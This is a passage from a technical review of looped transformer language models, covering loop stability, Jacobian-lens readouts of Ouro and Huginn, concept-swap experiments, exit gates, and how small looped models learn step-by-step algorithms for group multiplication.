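The four main models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of instability, so Blayney and colleagues trained versions of Parcae 140M in which a single number, ρ, replaces the matrix A. They set ρ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They trained the models with about eight loops on average and never more than 16, then tested them with up to 128.

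At ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran more loops than it had trained on. Its mixing profile also drifted away from the one at loop 16. Perplexity stayed steady in the models with smaller ρ, and at ρ = 0.25 the mixing profile barely changed. Since only ρ varied, this is good evidence that it controls whether extra loops do harm.

Ouro fits the same pattern. Its mixing profile drifts after the fourth loop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that two extra loops lowered the smaller Ouro model's accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt from 60.5% to 58.0%.

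However, a model can be stable without benefiting from extra loops. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* reports that a retrofitted TinyLlama trained with four loops scored 17.6% on GSM8K when run with one loop, 38.0% with four and 37.9% with 32. If the state has stopped changing, another loop can't improve or damage the answer. The mixing profile also stays the same because the state has stopped changing, so it isn't separate evidence that the layers are still doing anything useful.

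### Small steps within a block, larger ones between blocks

Blayney and colleagues studied models with one loop. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with three separate loops in a row. Layer 4 repeats by itself, then layers 5 and 6 repeat as a pair, then layer 7 repeats by itself.

Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly, usually within five to ten repetitions. Pappone and colleagues describe consecutive steps as increasingly orthogonal, or closer to right angles. But in later training checkpoints the cosine between them was about 0.5 to 0.65, or roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so each step still pointed partly in the same direction as the last.

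The state moved much further when it passed from one loop to the next than in a typical step inside a loop. Pappone and colleagues divided this jump by the average step in the preceding loop and got ratios well above 1. The ratio depends partly on how long the loop runs, because shrinking steps lower the average. If the steps are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, a jump of 4 gives a ratio of about 2. If the loop runs for four more steps, each half the size of the last, the same jump gives a ratio of about 4. Some of the jump may also come from the random noise that the researchers inject into each looped block.

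Even so, the main pattern is the same in both studies: moving to a different layer changes the state considerably, while repeating the same weights changes it less and less. Pappone and colleagues interpret the small steps as refinement and the large ones as coarser changes due to depth. However, they measured only distances and angles in one small model, and a small step could still change the model's answer.

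### How much a stable role explains

Blayney and colleagues conclude that each layer specialises in one part of a repeating cycle. This must be true in the later loops of models that settle, because a layer that receives the same input makes the same contribution. The claim is more interesting for the early loops, where the state is still changing and most of the useful computation happens. The evidence for those loops is mainly the mixing score and accuracy averaged over many questions.

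A head can keep the same mixing score while reading something different in every loop. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found that attention shifts between loops in a small looped transformer that follows a chain of relations between entities. At the position where the model gives its answer, attention concentrates on one relation and moves one token further along the chain with each loop. If attention stays equally concentrated, the mixing score is constant. The description "read the next relation" fits every loop, but it omits which relation the head reads, and the answer depends on that.

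Olszowiec and colleagues used a finer measure, describing each head by eight statistics, including how much attention it gives to the first token, the previous token and nearby text. They compared how much a head's statistics changed between loops with how much they differed between heads. The resulting score is 0 if a head's role is fixed and 1 if it has no distinct role. The eight models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, with Ouro 1.4B highest, so heads mostly stayed recognisable from loop to loop.

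They examined only the last layer of each loop, and another of their tests on that layer shows how much the eight statistics can leave out. They gave the models passages that stated the answer to a question and measured how strongly the final prompt token attended to that answer. In Ouro 1.4B, the answer at first received 0.12 times as much attention as it would if the layer spread its attention evenly. By the last loop, this had risen sixteenfold, to 1.95 times. The layer became far more focused on the relevant words even though its heads kept their general style of attention.

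Neither study intervened on a single loop to find out what a layer contributes there. One could take a layer's output from loop 2, insert it in loop 3 and see whether the answer changes. Such a test has to use early loops. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that once the state has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop or comparing it with its neighbours reveals nothing about how the model got there.

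## What Ouro and Huginn carry from one loop to the next

Wang and Reid studied what one loop passes to the next in Ouro-2.6B, with its usual four loops, and in Huginn, with 16. For comparison, they used Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 separate layers. After decoding states throughout each run and then changing them in particular loops, they concluded that Ouro recomputes the same concept in every loop. Huginn keeps an answer readable through all 16 loops, but only while the original text keeps entering its core.

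### Translating a state by its effects

Their main tool was the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Unlike the logit lens, it converts a state before applying the output layer, using measurements of how small changes to that state affect a later state.

Let h_v be the state at layer v and h_t the state at a later layer t, called the target. The Jacobian ∂h_t/∂h_v is a matrix that gives the change in each component of h_t per unit of change in each component of h_v. It differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average over many texts:

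J_v = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v

lens(h_v) = softmax(W norm(J_v h_v))

Here W is the output matrix, norm is the final normalisation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that if J_v is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

The averaging determines what the lens can detect. Suppose pushing the state in direction a raises the score of "Italy" by 2 in every text, while pushing it in direction b raises the score by 5 in half the texts and lowers it by 5 in the rest. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens keeps a and drops b, even though b has a larger effect in each text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derive the general rule that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later token positions and consistent across contexts.

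The lens also multiplies the whole state by a matrix that describes only small changes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the resulting error grows with the distance between the layer and the target. Barez and colleagues note that the lens works mainly with single tokens, so it may miss an idea that has no one-token name.

A major advantage of the lens over a plain readout is that it gives every token a direction at each layer. Moving the layer's activation along that direction raises the token's score at the target. Researchers can use these directions to add, delete or swap concepts and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

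### A lens for each virtual layer

Wang and Reid unrolled each looped model so that every virtual layer had its own lens. The Jacobian for one virtual layer covers all the computation between that layer and the target, including later applications of the same weights. They fitted all the lenses on the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

The lens failed when its target was the model's final state, the usual choice for an ordinary model. In Ouro's first three loops, it produced only punctuation. With a target at the end of each loop instead, it produced sensible words from the same states. In Huginn, each lens worked only in the one or two loops before its target.

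The spacing of targets can create false trends. With targets at only four of Huginn's loops, concepts seemed to accumulate over the loops because later layers happened to lie closer to a target. With a target at every loop, the number of concepts rose during the first few loops and then stayed roughly level until the coda.

### One program or a deeper network?

A looped model could be a deeper network that happens to reuse weights, or one program that runs several times. Wang and Reid tested both descriptions by measuring the cosine similarity between the lens matrices of different virtual layers.

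Virtual layers that share weights were no more similar than others in their effect on Ouro's final output. Applications of the same physical layer had an average similarity of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs of virtual layers. This comparison is slightly unfair because similarity falls with distance, and applications of the same layer are 80 virtual layers apart on average, compared with about 64 for all pairs. The better evidence is that similarity fell smoothly with distance, with no rise at 48, 96 or 144 layers, where the same weights recur.

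The matrices were nearly the same from loop to loop when measured by each layer's effect on the end of its own loop. In Ouro, matrices at the same position in different loops had a similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for matrices at different positions. In Huginn, lenses with targets at loops 8 and 12 had a similarity of 0.9991, but only 0.43 when shifted by one loop.

Shared weights alone don't guarantee this match, because a function's slope can vary from point to point. For example, x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. But if the state has stopped changing, the same weights must give the same Jacobian. Much of Huginn's state has probably settled by loop 8, so we may learn little about its early loops from the figure of 0.9991. Ouro's matrices likewise agreed best between loops 3 and 4, at 0.988.

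Both descriptions are therefore correct. A layer has a similar average effect on the state at the end of each loop, but its effect on the final answer depends on how many loops remain.

### Rebuilding "Italy"

Wang and Reid traced one idea through Ouro by giving it a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The riddle never mentions Italy, so the model must have inferred it if a state represents Italy. In the middle layers of the first loop, the lens gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second, third and fourth loops, it gave "Italy".

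Other questions took fewer or more loops. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was already the top prediction after one loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of loop 2, but the answer did not stabilize in the middle layers until loop 4.

They then tested whether the averaged Jacobian could carry "Italy" from one state to another. They had checked separately that both states represented it.

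| Path | Virtual layers apart | Cosine between mapped and actual state | "Italy" recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map from loop 2 to loop 3 predicted the overall state better than Qwen's map did, but it did not preserve the concept. Wang and Reid infer that Ouro converts its results into a form suited to the output layer at the end of each loop, and that the next loop converts them back. This fits Blayney and colleagues' finding that logit-lens accuracy falls in the early layers of Ouro's later loops.

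The claim that the concept is destroyed at the loop boundary goes further than the evidence, which comes from one riddle and a lens that is a single averaged matrix. Loop 3's layers are nonlinear and can respond differently to each text, so they might recover "Italy" from the loop-end state in a way that the averaging cancels out. In that case, the information did cross the boundary.

In a second prompt, Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. They counted one occurrence of a concept wherever the model's states had a sizeable component along that concept's direction. In Ouro, the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while the count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, fell from 259 in loop 2 to 188. Huginn answered "euro", and Italy and related words hardly appeared in its states.

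### Swapping and deleting concepts

Interventions can show whether later loops undo a change. Wang and Reid used questions whose answer depends on an unstated concept, and swapped that concept for another along the lens directions. For example, if the concept is France and the question asks for the capital, a swap to Italy should change the answer from Paris to Rome. They ran 192 trials, 48 in each of four categories, and made the swap at every token position.

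| Loops with the swap in Ouro | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |

Making the swap only in loop 3 changed 29% of answers. In Qwen, which has no loops, the swap succeeded in 42% of trials. Ouro's rates are limited because it answered only 66% of the underlying questions correctly without any intervention.

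When a swap in loop 2 failed, later loops seem to have rebuilt the original answer. At the end of loop 2, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among all tokens. By loop 4 it had dropped to 44, and the original answer ranked first again. No later loop could undo a swap in loop 4, so failures there had another cause. The original answer already ranked first, and the swap raised the new one only to a median rank of 11.

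Wang and Reid conclude that a change has to span every remaining loop. Their breakdown by category supports this for months and animals but barely for countries, where changing one loop worked almost as well as changing three. Ouro therefore doesn't always restore the original concept. They note that the directions for different countries are further apart than those for months, which may make a single swap cleaner.

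They also deleted concepts and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. One version removed the direction of the concept the question depends on, and the other removed the ten token directions that best reconstruct the state at each position. The early deletion covers loop 2 in Ouro and a series of loops ending at loop 12 in Huginn.

| What they deleted | Ouro, answers kept | Huginn, answers kept |
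|---|---|---|
| One direction, early | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |
| One direction, last loops only | 32 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| Ten directions, early | 6 of 42 | 27 of 28 |
| Ten directions, last loops only | 0 of 42 | 0 of 28 |
| Ten random directions, all tested loops | 37 of 42 | 26 of 28 |

Ouro's perfect score after one direction is removed early could mean either that later loops rebuilt the concept or that the remaining directions carried enough of it all along. The recovery of the original answer after swaps is better evidence for rebuilding. The ten-direction test shows that rebuilding has limits, although it removes more than one concept and probably far more of the state than removing ten random directions does.

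The models differ most in the third row, where Huginn recovered from losing ten directions and Ouro usually did not. Input injection plausibly explains this, because it lets Huginn's later loops start over from undamaged information. In Ouro, deleting directions at every token position may also remove what the next loop would need to rebuild them.

### How Huginn keeps an answer

When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable in Huginn by the second or third loop and stayed readable through the sixteenth. When the prompt asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "French" appeared by the third loop. Neither word was in the prompts, but these are only a few examples, and they don't overturn Lu and colleagues' null result on intermediate steps in arithmetic.

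An answer could stay readable because the state stores it or because each loop recomputes it. Wang and Reid distinguished the two by altering the injected input without directly changing the state. If the state stored the answer, a late change to the input should make little difference.

In the first test, they scaled down the injected input. Reducing it to a quarter of its normal strength or less changed the model's next token on all eight prompts, even when they reduced it only in the last four of 16 loops. When they cut off the input after half the loops, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, which is close to chance.

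This result alone could mean that the cut broke the core, which always received the injected input in training. The second test avoids that problem by replacing the injected input partway through with the encoding of another prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began after 12 loops. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one ranked near first within about four.

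The earlier equation x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e behaves the same way. With e = 4, the state settles at 8. The table shows what happens if the input then changes.

| Input from now on | Start | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Changes to 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Drops to 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, every loop halves the state and the input supplies the other half, so the 8 only looks stored. Huginn's state seems to persist in a similar way, with a memory of about two loops. Its training encouraged this, because a core can reach the same state from any random start only if the influence of earlier states fades. The input tests cover only eight prompts and three pairs, but all gave the same result.

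### Why the two models differ

Wang and Reid attribute the break at Ouro's loop boundaries to deep supervision. Their evidence for the break includes a test of whether lens matrices combine by multiplication. For any one text, the Jacobian from layer v to layer t equals the product of the Jacobians from v to w and from w to t. This needn't hold for Jacobians averaged over texts. If both factors are 1 for one text and −1 for another, the average product is 1, but the product of the averages is 0.

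In Ouro, multiplying the average matrices from either side of a loop boundary nearly reproduced the average taken directly across it, with a cosine of 0.94 to 1, but in Huginn the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.84. Huginn's effects before and after a boundary therefore vary with the text in related ways, and averaging them separately loses that relationship.

Deep supervision is a reasonable explanation for Ouro's cleaner boundaries, but Wang and Reid tested only one trained model of each design. Ouro and Huginn also differ in input injection, the number of looped layers, the number of loops and the training data. The experiments gave similar results on a version of Ouro with extra reasoning training (35% of swaps succeeded across all loops, and 17% in loop 2 alone), but that model started from the same weights, so it is not an independent test of the design.

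Running the swap and deletion tests on models that differ only in whether the loop receives injected input would separate the effect of injection from that of supervision. Huang and colleagues trained such models with 730 million parameters. In their Huginn-style layout, injection raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks from 48.3 to 54.9 and lowered the score on competition maths from 32.8 to 29.2. They did not examine what the states contain.

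Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to remember and counted how many they could recover with the lens. The counts were 0.7 for Qwen, 1.8 for Huginn and 2.4 for Ouro, although Qwen is by far the largest model. Scoring the same states differently at least roughly doubled the counts. These figures probably reflect the lens more than the models' memory, because the lens is built from effects on a target state and gives almost no signal for a word that a model is holding but not using.

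A concept that the lens doesn't show may therefore still be in the state. Huginn's state could even contain an unused trace of the old answer after the input changes. That would not undermine the replacement test, because its main result is the change in Huginn's output.

### When Ouro's prediction settles

Ouro's states at the end of each loop can be read without a Jacobian lens, because training prepared them for the output layer. Wang and Reid found that the top prediction after loop 3 matched the final one for 92% of tokens. Most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests also comes in the early loops. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-2.6B scored 51.6%, 67.6%, 73.6% and 74.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after one, two, three and four loops.

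The keys and values that Ouro stores for later tokens show a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues let all four loops use only the fourth loop's keys and values while the model generated text, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 78.9%. With only the first loop's keys and values, it fell to 18.7%. Later tokens seem to need the final states of earlier tokens rather than the intermediate ones, and even the early loops can use those final states. When the model processed the prompt, however, each loop needed its own keys and values.

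Ouro's exit gate provides another measure of when computation could stop. After loop t, it converts the state into λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

pₜ = λₜ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop receives whatever probability is left. Averaged over Wikipedia text, Wang and Reid found probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the four loops. In use, the model stops once the running total passes a threshold that the user sets. A token with exactly these probabilities would have totals of 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1, so it would stop at loop 3 with a threshold of 0.5 and at loop 4 with a threshold of 0.6.

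Wang and Reid treat the gate as separate support for the view that Ouro has mostly settled by loop 3. It isn't very separate, because its training relied on the same loop-end predictions. Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate together with the model. They then froze the model and trained the gate to continue when another loop improved the prediction. If I is the reduction in loss, the training label for continuing is

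w = σ(50 (I − 0.005))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula counts a loop that made things worse as I = 0, so w never falls below about 0.44. Even when a loop brings no benefit, the label favours stopping by only 56 to 44. The gate's probabilities therefore partly reflect this choice of formula, and one can't take them as a direct measurement of how finished the answer is.

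### How training shapes the loop-end predictions

The gate also affected the states it now evaluates, because its probabilities weighted the training loss. A loop where the gate rarely stopped had less influence on the model. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) separated the gate's effect on training from its evaluation of the states, using small models that solve arithmetic expressions in up to six loops.

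Some models learned a gate jointly with their other weights, while others used fixed loss weights that favoured early loops. Models trained with fixed loss weights reached 95% accuracy after 1.4 loops on average when they stopped once the top answer was clearly ahead. Models with learned gates needed 2.8 or 3.6 loops, depending on the type of gate. Popescu and colleagues then froze the models and trained new gates. The new gates worked well on the states from fixed-weight training but brought no improvement on the states from joint training. This suggests that the problem with joint training was mostly in the states it produced rather than in the gate's ability to choose among them.

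On Ouro itself, they could compare only stopping rules. Simple rules based on confidence or on changes in the state were more accurate than the gate in five of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins. The gate is still useful in practice. According to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), letting tokens stop at different depths gave better accuracy on GSM8K than using a fixed depth with the same average number of loops. This held for Ouro's gate and for a rule that stops Huginn once it converges.

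Training can change the apparent timing even more. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models to memorise facts about invented people. When the loss covered only the last of eight loops, the facts became readable gradually, reaching 95% of their final readability after about 3.8 loops for 20,000 people and 6.7 loops for 100,000. When every loop had its own loss and its own readout, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. An answer may therefore first appear in loop 3 because training didn't reward producing it earlier, rather than because the task needs three loops.

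### What a loop-end prediction can miss

A loss at every loop also leaves some properties of the state uncontrolled. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, showed this for the length of the state vector. Normalisation before the output layer removes length, so the states (3, 4) and (300, 400) give the same prediction. The loss therefore can't directly penalise a state for growing, even though the same update in the next loop changes the direction of a longer state less. Adding (1, 0) turns (3, 4) by about 8 degrees but turns (300, 400) by less than a tenth of a degree.

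In one experiment, models with 44 million and 129 million parameters were trained to loop four times without normalising the state between loops. With a loss at every loop, the average length of the state reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. When the output layer read the state without normalising it, the lengths stayed at 44 and 77. The models with huge states gave nearly the same predictions after one loop as after four. Their later loops had lost most of their influence, which could be mistaken for fast convergence if only the predictions at the end of each loop were examined.

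Ouro and Huginn avoid this failure by normalising the state between loops. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that the state diverges without normalisation. But other information could affect the next loop without affecting the current prediction. *Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026) also notes that a direct readout of Huginn's loop-end state skips the coda, which sits between that state and the output layer.

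### Decoding from the difference between loops

Loop-end predictions can also reveal something in combination that the last one doesn't provide alone. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, improved looped models' answers by extending the change between the first loop and the last. If z₁ and z_R are the token scores after the first and last loops, their method uses

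z′ = z_R + ω (z_R − z₁)

where ω sets how far to extend the change. Suppose answer A scores 2 after both loops, while B rises from 1 to 1.8. Ordinary decoding picks A. With ω = 0.5, B gets 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2 and wins.

The method raised the reasoning version of Ouro-2.6B from 61.9% to 73.3% on a 30-problem maths competition. A variant that combines the states before the coda raised Huginn from 22.6% to 31.7% on a programming test. Neither model needed further training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gains came almost entirely from close decisions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where the models were least confident, and by at most 0.4 points where they were most confident.

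The size of the gain depends on which early loop is used as the reference. In Huginn, the first loop's prediction differed from the final one on 51% of ARC-Challenge questions, and using it added 3.1 points. By loop 16 of 32, the predictions differed on only 7% of questions, and the gain was 0.2 points. Moving scores back towards the early prediction made the models worse.

These results fit iterative refinement, since on average the loops move close decisions in a useful direction but stop before moving them far enough. However, they could also fit other explanations. Contrasting a strong model with a separate, weaker one can also improve answers, even though neither model refines the other's estimate. The method needs only an early prediction with systematic mistakes, which a step-by-step computation that stops too soon could also produce.

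## Group multiplication and the test for a step-by-step algorithm

Ordinary text rarely specifies the intermediate results a model should compute, which makes it hard to tell refinement from step-by-step computation in Ouro and Huginn. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by training about 170 small looped transformers, mostly on tasks in which every intermediate result has a known value. Many of the models solved a steady number of positions per loop, but common tests of looped models can't detect this.

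### Running products

A group is a set of operations, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards, in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. The model reads a sequence of operations and must output, at every position, the combined effect of the operations so far. In this example, three cards start in the order A B C.

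| Position | Operation | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap the first two cards | B A C |
| 2 | move the first card to the end | A C B |
| 3 | swap the first two cards | C A B |
| 4 | move the first card to the end | A B C |

A model could apply the operations one at a time, or it could combine neighbouring operations first. Swapping the first two cards and then moving the first card to the end has the same effect as swapping the last two cards. The sequence above repeats this pair of operations, and swapping the last two cards twice restores the original order, so the answer is again A B C, after two rounds of combining instead of four steps. The general method is called a parallel scan. Each round doubles the number of operations that a result covers, so 32 operations need five rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes a transformer that carries out one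 such round per layer.

For some groups, a model with a fixed number of layers can multiply sequences of any length. With addition modulo 60, for example, it can add all the numbers at once. Zhang and colleagues used that group and three groups of reorderings: all 24 reorderings of four objects (S₄), 60 of the reorderings of five objects (A₅), and all 120 reorderings of five objects (S₅). Fixed-depth shortcuts exist for S₄, but complexity theorists believe none exist for A₅ or S₅.

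Groups also rule out one way of getting the right answer without the intermediate results. Liang and colleagues trained looped models on a different task, in which each step multiplies a number by x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. If M is 50 and x is 10, then 3 and 8 both become 31, so a model can lose the distinction between them and still answer correctly. On some tasks of this kind, the models answered correctly at lengths beyond those in training, although many of the intermediate values were hard to decode from their states. In a group, multiplying two different running products by the same element always gives different results, because every operation can be reversed.

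The models loop a block of two or four layers and have between 1.6 million and 25 million parameters. Most have no position encodings, and training used sequences of up to 32 operations.

### Why tests on late loops miss the algorithm

Let G be one complete loop on a given input. Suppose the model runs 20 loops and reaches a fixed point h* after loop 8, so G(h*) = h*. Skipping loop 15 can't change the output, because the remaining loops still start from h* and each one returns h*. The states after loops 14 and 15 are both h*, so they match perfectly, as do any features extracted from them. The Jacobian of G is also the same in both loops, because it depends only on the state at which it is measured.

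None of these steps depends on what happened in the first eight loops, so a model that solved one position per loop would give the same results as one that solved every position in the first loop.

If every loop applies the same function G and receives no loop number, skipping loop 3 gives the same final state as skipping loop 15, because either way the model applies G 19 times instead of 20. The skipping test therefore shows only whether 19 loops are enough. The test is no more informative when the state has nearly settled, because if each late loop moves the state by at most ε, running k fewer loops changes the final state by at most kε.

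Zhang and colleagues trained 64 models to see how much this matters in practice. Half computed the running parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones so far is odd), and half added one to a binary number. The models also differed in input injection, position encodings, the rule for choosing the number of loops, and the random seed. All 64 were perfect at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. Among four models that differed only in their seed, it ranged from 10% to 95%.

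The usual tests could not explain these differences. Fifty models solved enough longer inputs to be tested by skipping a loop, and all 50 kept every correct answer. Jacobians of neighbouring loops were highly similar everywhere, at 0.85 to 0.99. Every similarity measure had a rank correlation with accuracy on longer inputs between -0.32 and 0.32. In the last third of the loops, each loop changed the state by less than 1%, so the models were close to the situation the proof describes.

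### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring when each answer stops changing. They apply the output layer after every loop and define a position's convergence time as the first loop from which its answer stays the same until the end. If the answers at one position over six loops are B, C, B, C, C, C, the convergence time is 4, even though C first appeared in loop 2. The convergence time of the whole input is that of its slowest position.

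How this time grows with input length helps to identify the algorithm. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Growth | 8 positions | 16 | 32 | 64 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 loops | 4 | 4 | 4 | a shortcut, or refinement of all positions together |
| Logarithmic | 3 loops | 4 | 5 | 6 | a parallel scan |
| Linear | 8 loops | 16 | 32 | 64 | serial computation |

The measure uses only inputs that the model solves, so failures on long inputs don't make the model look slow. But as with the logit lens, the state may contain an answer before the output layer can decode it, so convergence time is only an upper bound on when the model finished computing the answer.

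Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on a process that had to be serial by training parity models that received one new bit per loop. Convergence time rose by exactly one loop per position. They had no equally clean example of convergence time staying flat. In the comparison models, which were trained on parity with a fixed 12 loops, it still rose by about 0.4 loops per position over the short range of lengths they could solve.

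### A frontier that moves at the speed training requires

In every model that learned S₄ or A₅, the correct answers spread from the start of the sequence towards the end. Zhang and colleagues call the boundary between solved and unsolved positions the frontier, and it advances by a nearly constant number of positions per loop. The pattern is clearest in the S₅ models, where the frontier moves one position per loop and so should be halfway through a 32-position input after 16 loops.

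| Loops | 32 positions, expected | 32 positions, measured | 64 positions, expected | 64 positions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 26% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 16 | 50% | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| 24 | 75% | 78% | 37.5% | 38% |
| 32 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 51% |
| 48 | – | – | 75% | 64% |

The match is close until the last row, where the frontier begins to break down at positions well beyond the training length. Average accuracy rises smoothly here even though each position switches from wrong to right, as in the earlier example of graph questions that need different numbers of moves.

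The frontier's speed depends on how many loops the model had in training. If a model must solve n positions in T loops, the frontier must advance n/T positions per loop. These are the speeds of the small S₄ models.

| Loops in training for n positions | Required speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Across 23 models, measured speed was proportional to the required speed raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the required speed doubles the measured speed.

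A model that solves 32 positions in 16 loops must average at least two per loop, so the lower bound in this law is simple arithmetic. The empirical finding is that the models go no faster than necessary. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not search for faster solutions that would have been equally easy to learn, so they can't say that training avoids such solutions. The law also has limits, since A₅ models reached only about 2.5 positions per loop when training required 4, and parity models never went slower than 1 to 1.5, however many loops they had.

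The law predicts how many loops an input needs. At speed 2, an input with 48 positions needs 48/2 = 24 loops. Some S₄ models were trained on a logarithmic schedule, which gives an input of length n about log₂ n + 3 loops. For 48 positions this is nine loops, enough for a frontier at speed 2 to reach only position 18. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model at this length, and stopping after the number of loops the law predicts gave nearly the best accuracy of any loop count. Running much longer can reduce accuracy. On 32 positions, small S₄ models with this schedule were right 97% of the time after 16 loops but only 78% after 48.

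The amount of the algorithm completed in one loop therefore depends on training, and the same architecture can complete half a multiplication per loop or four. When a model with only two layers in its block solves four positions per loop, the block probably either combines some operations before the frontier reaches them, as a scan would, or handles several at once. The frontier only marks when answers become readable, so it isn't enough to tell which of these happens. Looped models that follow arrows in a graph also make more moves per loop when they have fewer loops, though their progress is less even.

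### Changing the state on either side of the frontier

A steadily moving frontier could also appear if the model worked out all the answers early and then made them readable one by one. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by replacing the state at one position after one loop with a different state, then running the remaining loops. Positions before the altered one never changed. The architecture probably guarantees this, because a transformer without position encodings can learn the order of its input only if each position attends to earlier positions but not later ones.

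Later positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while the answers at positions it had not yet reached became wrong. The boundary between these two groups moved at the same speed as the frontier in the decoded answers. Positions therefore depend on earlier states only until they are solved, which is good evidence that the frontier reflects real computation.

Whether the altered position itself recovered depended on the model. In the S₄ and S₅ models, 95% to 99% of the answers damaged behind the frontier stayed wrong, while one A₅ model repaired all but 2% within a loop. When the researchers copied in a whole solved prefix from another input, the S₄ model kept the copied answers at 97% or more of the positions, while the A₅ model returned to its own answers at 99%.

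The A₅ model computes its answers in order, as a step-by-step algorithm does, but it also corrects stored results, as refinement does. Recovery from damage is therefore not enough to identify refinement, and an experimenter also has to check the order in which answers appear.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the output of one module at a time. Nearly all the damage to other positions came through the attention module in the block's first layer, and the second layer's attention had less than about a tenth as much effect. This identifies the first layer's attention as the part of the shared block that moves the frontier forward, which could not be determined from decoding alone.

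### Does weight tying cause the serial algorithm?

Ordinary transformers seem to solve similar tasks with scans. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to track objects through a series of reorderings. They changed the first operation in the input, restored the original states for the first k positions at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. The prefix they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as it would in a scan that doubles its reach at each layer. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

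Part of this difference could be due to depth. A model with 12 layers can't process 100 operations one layer at a time, but a looped model with one loop per position can. The models with the logarithmic schedule are a better test because they had about eight loops for 32 positions, more than the five rounds that a scan needs. They still learned a linear frontier that was too slow to finish. Adding learned position encodings, which would make a scan easier to build, did not change this.

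To isolate the effect of tying, Zhang and colleagues trained models that always apply 12 layers but have between 1 and 12 different sets of weights. In one version of the experiment, every model had the same width. In the other, models with more sets of weights were narrower, so that every model had the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy on 64 positions, averaged over three seeds.

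| Sets of weights | S₄, same width | S₄, same parameters | A₅, same width | A₅, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully tied) | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 6 | 32% | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| 12 (untied) | 26% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

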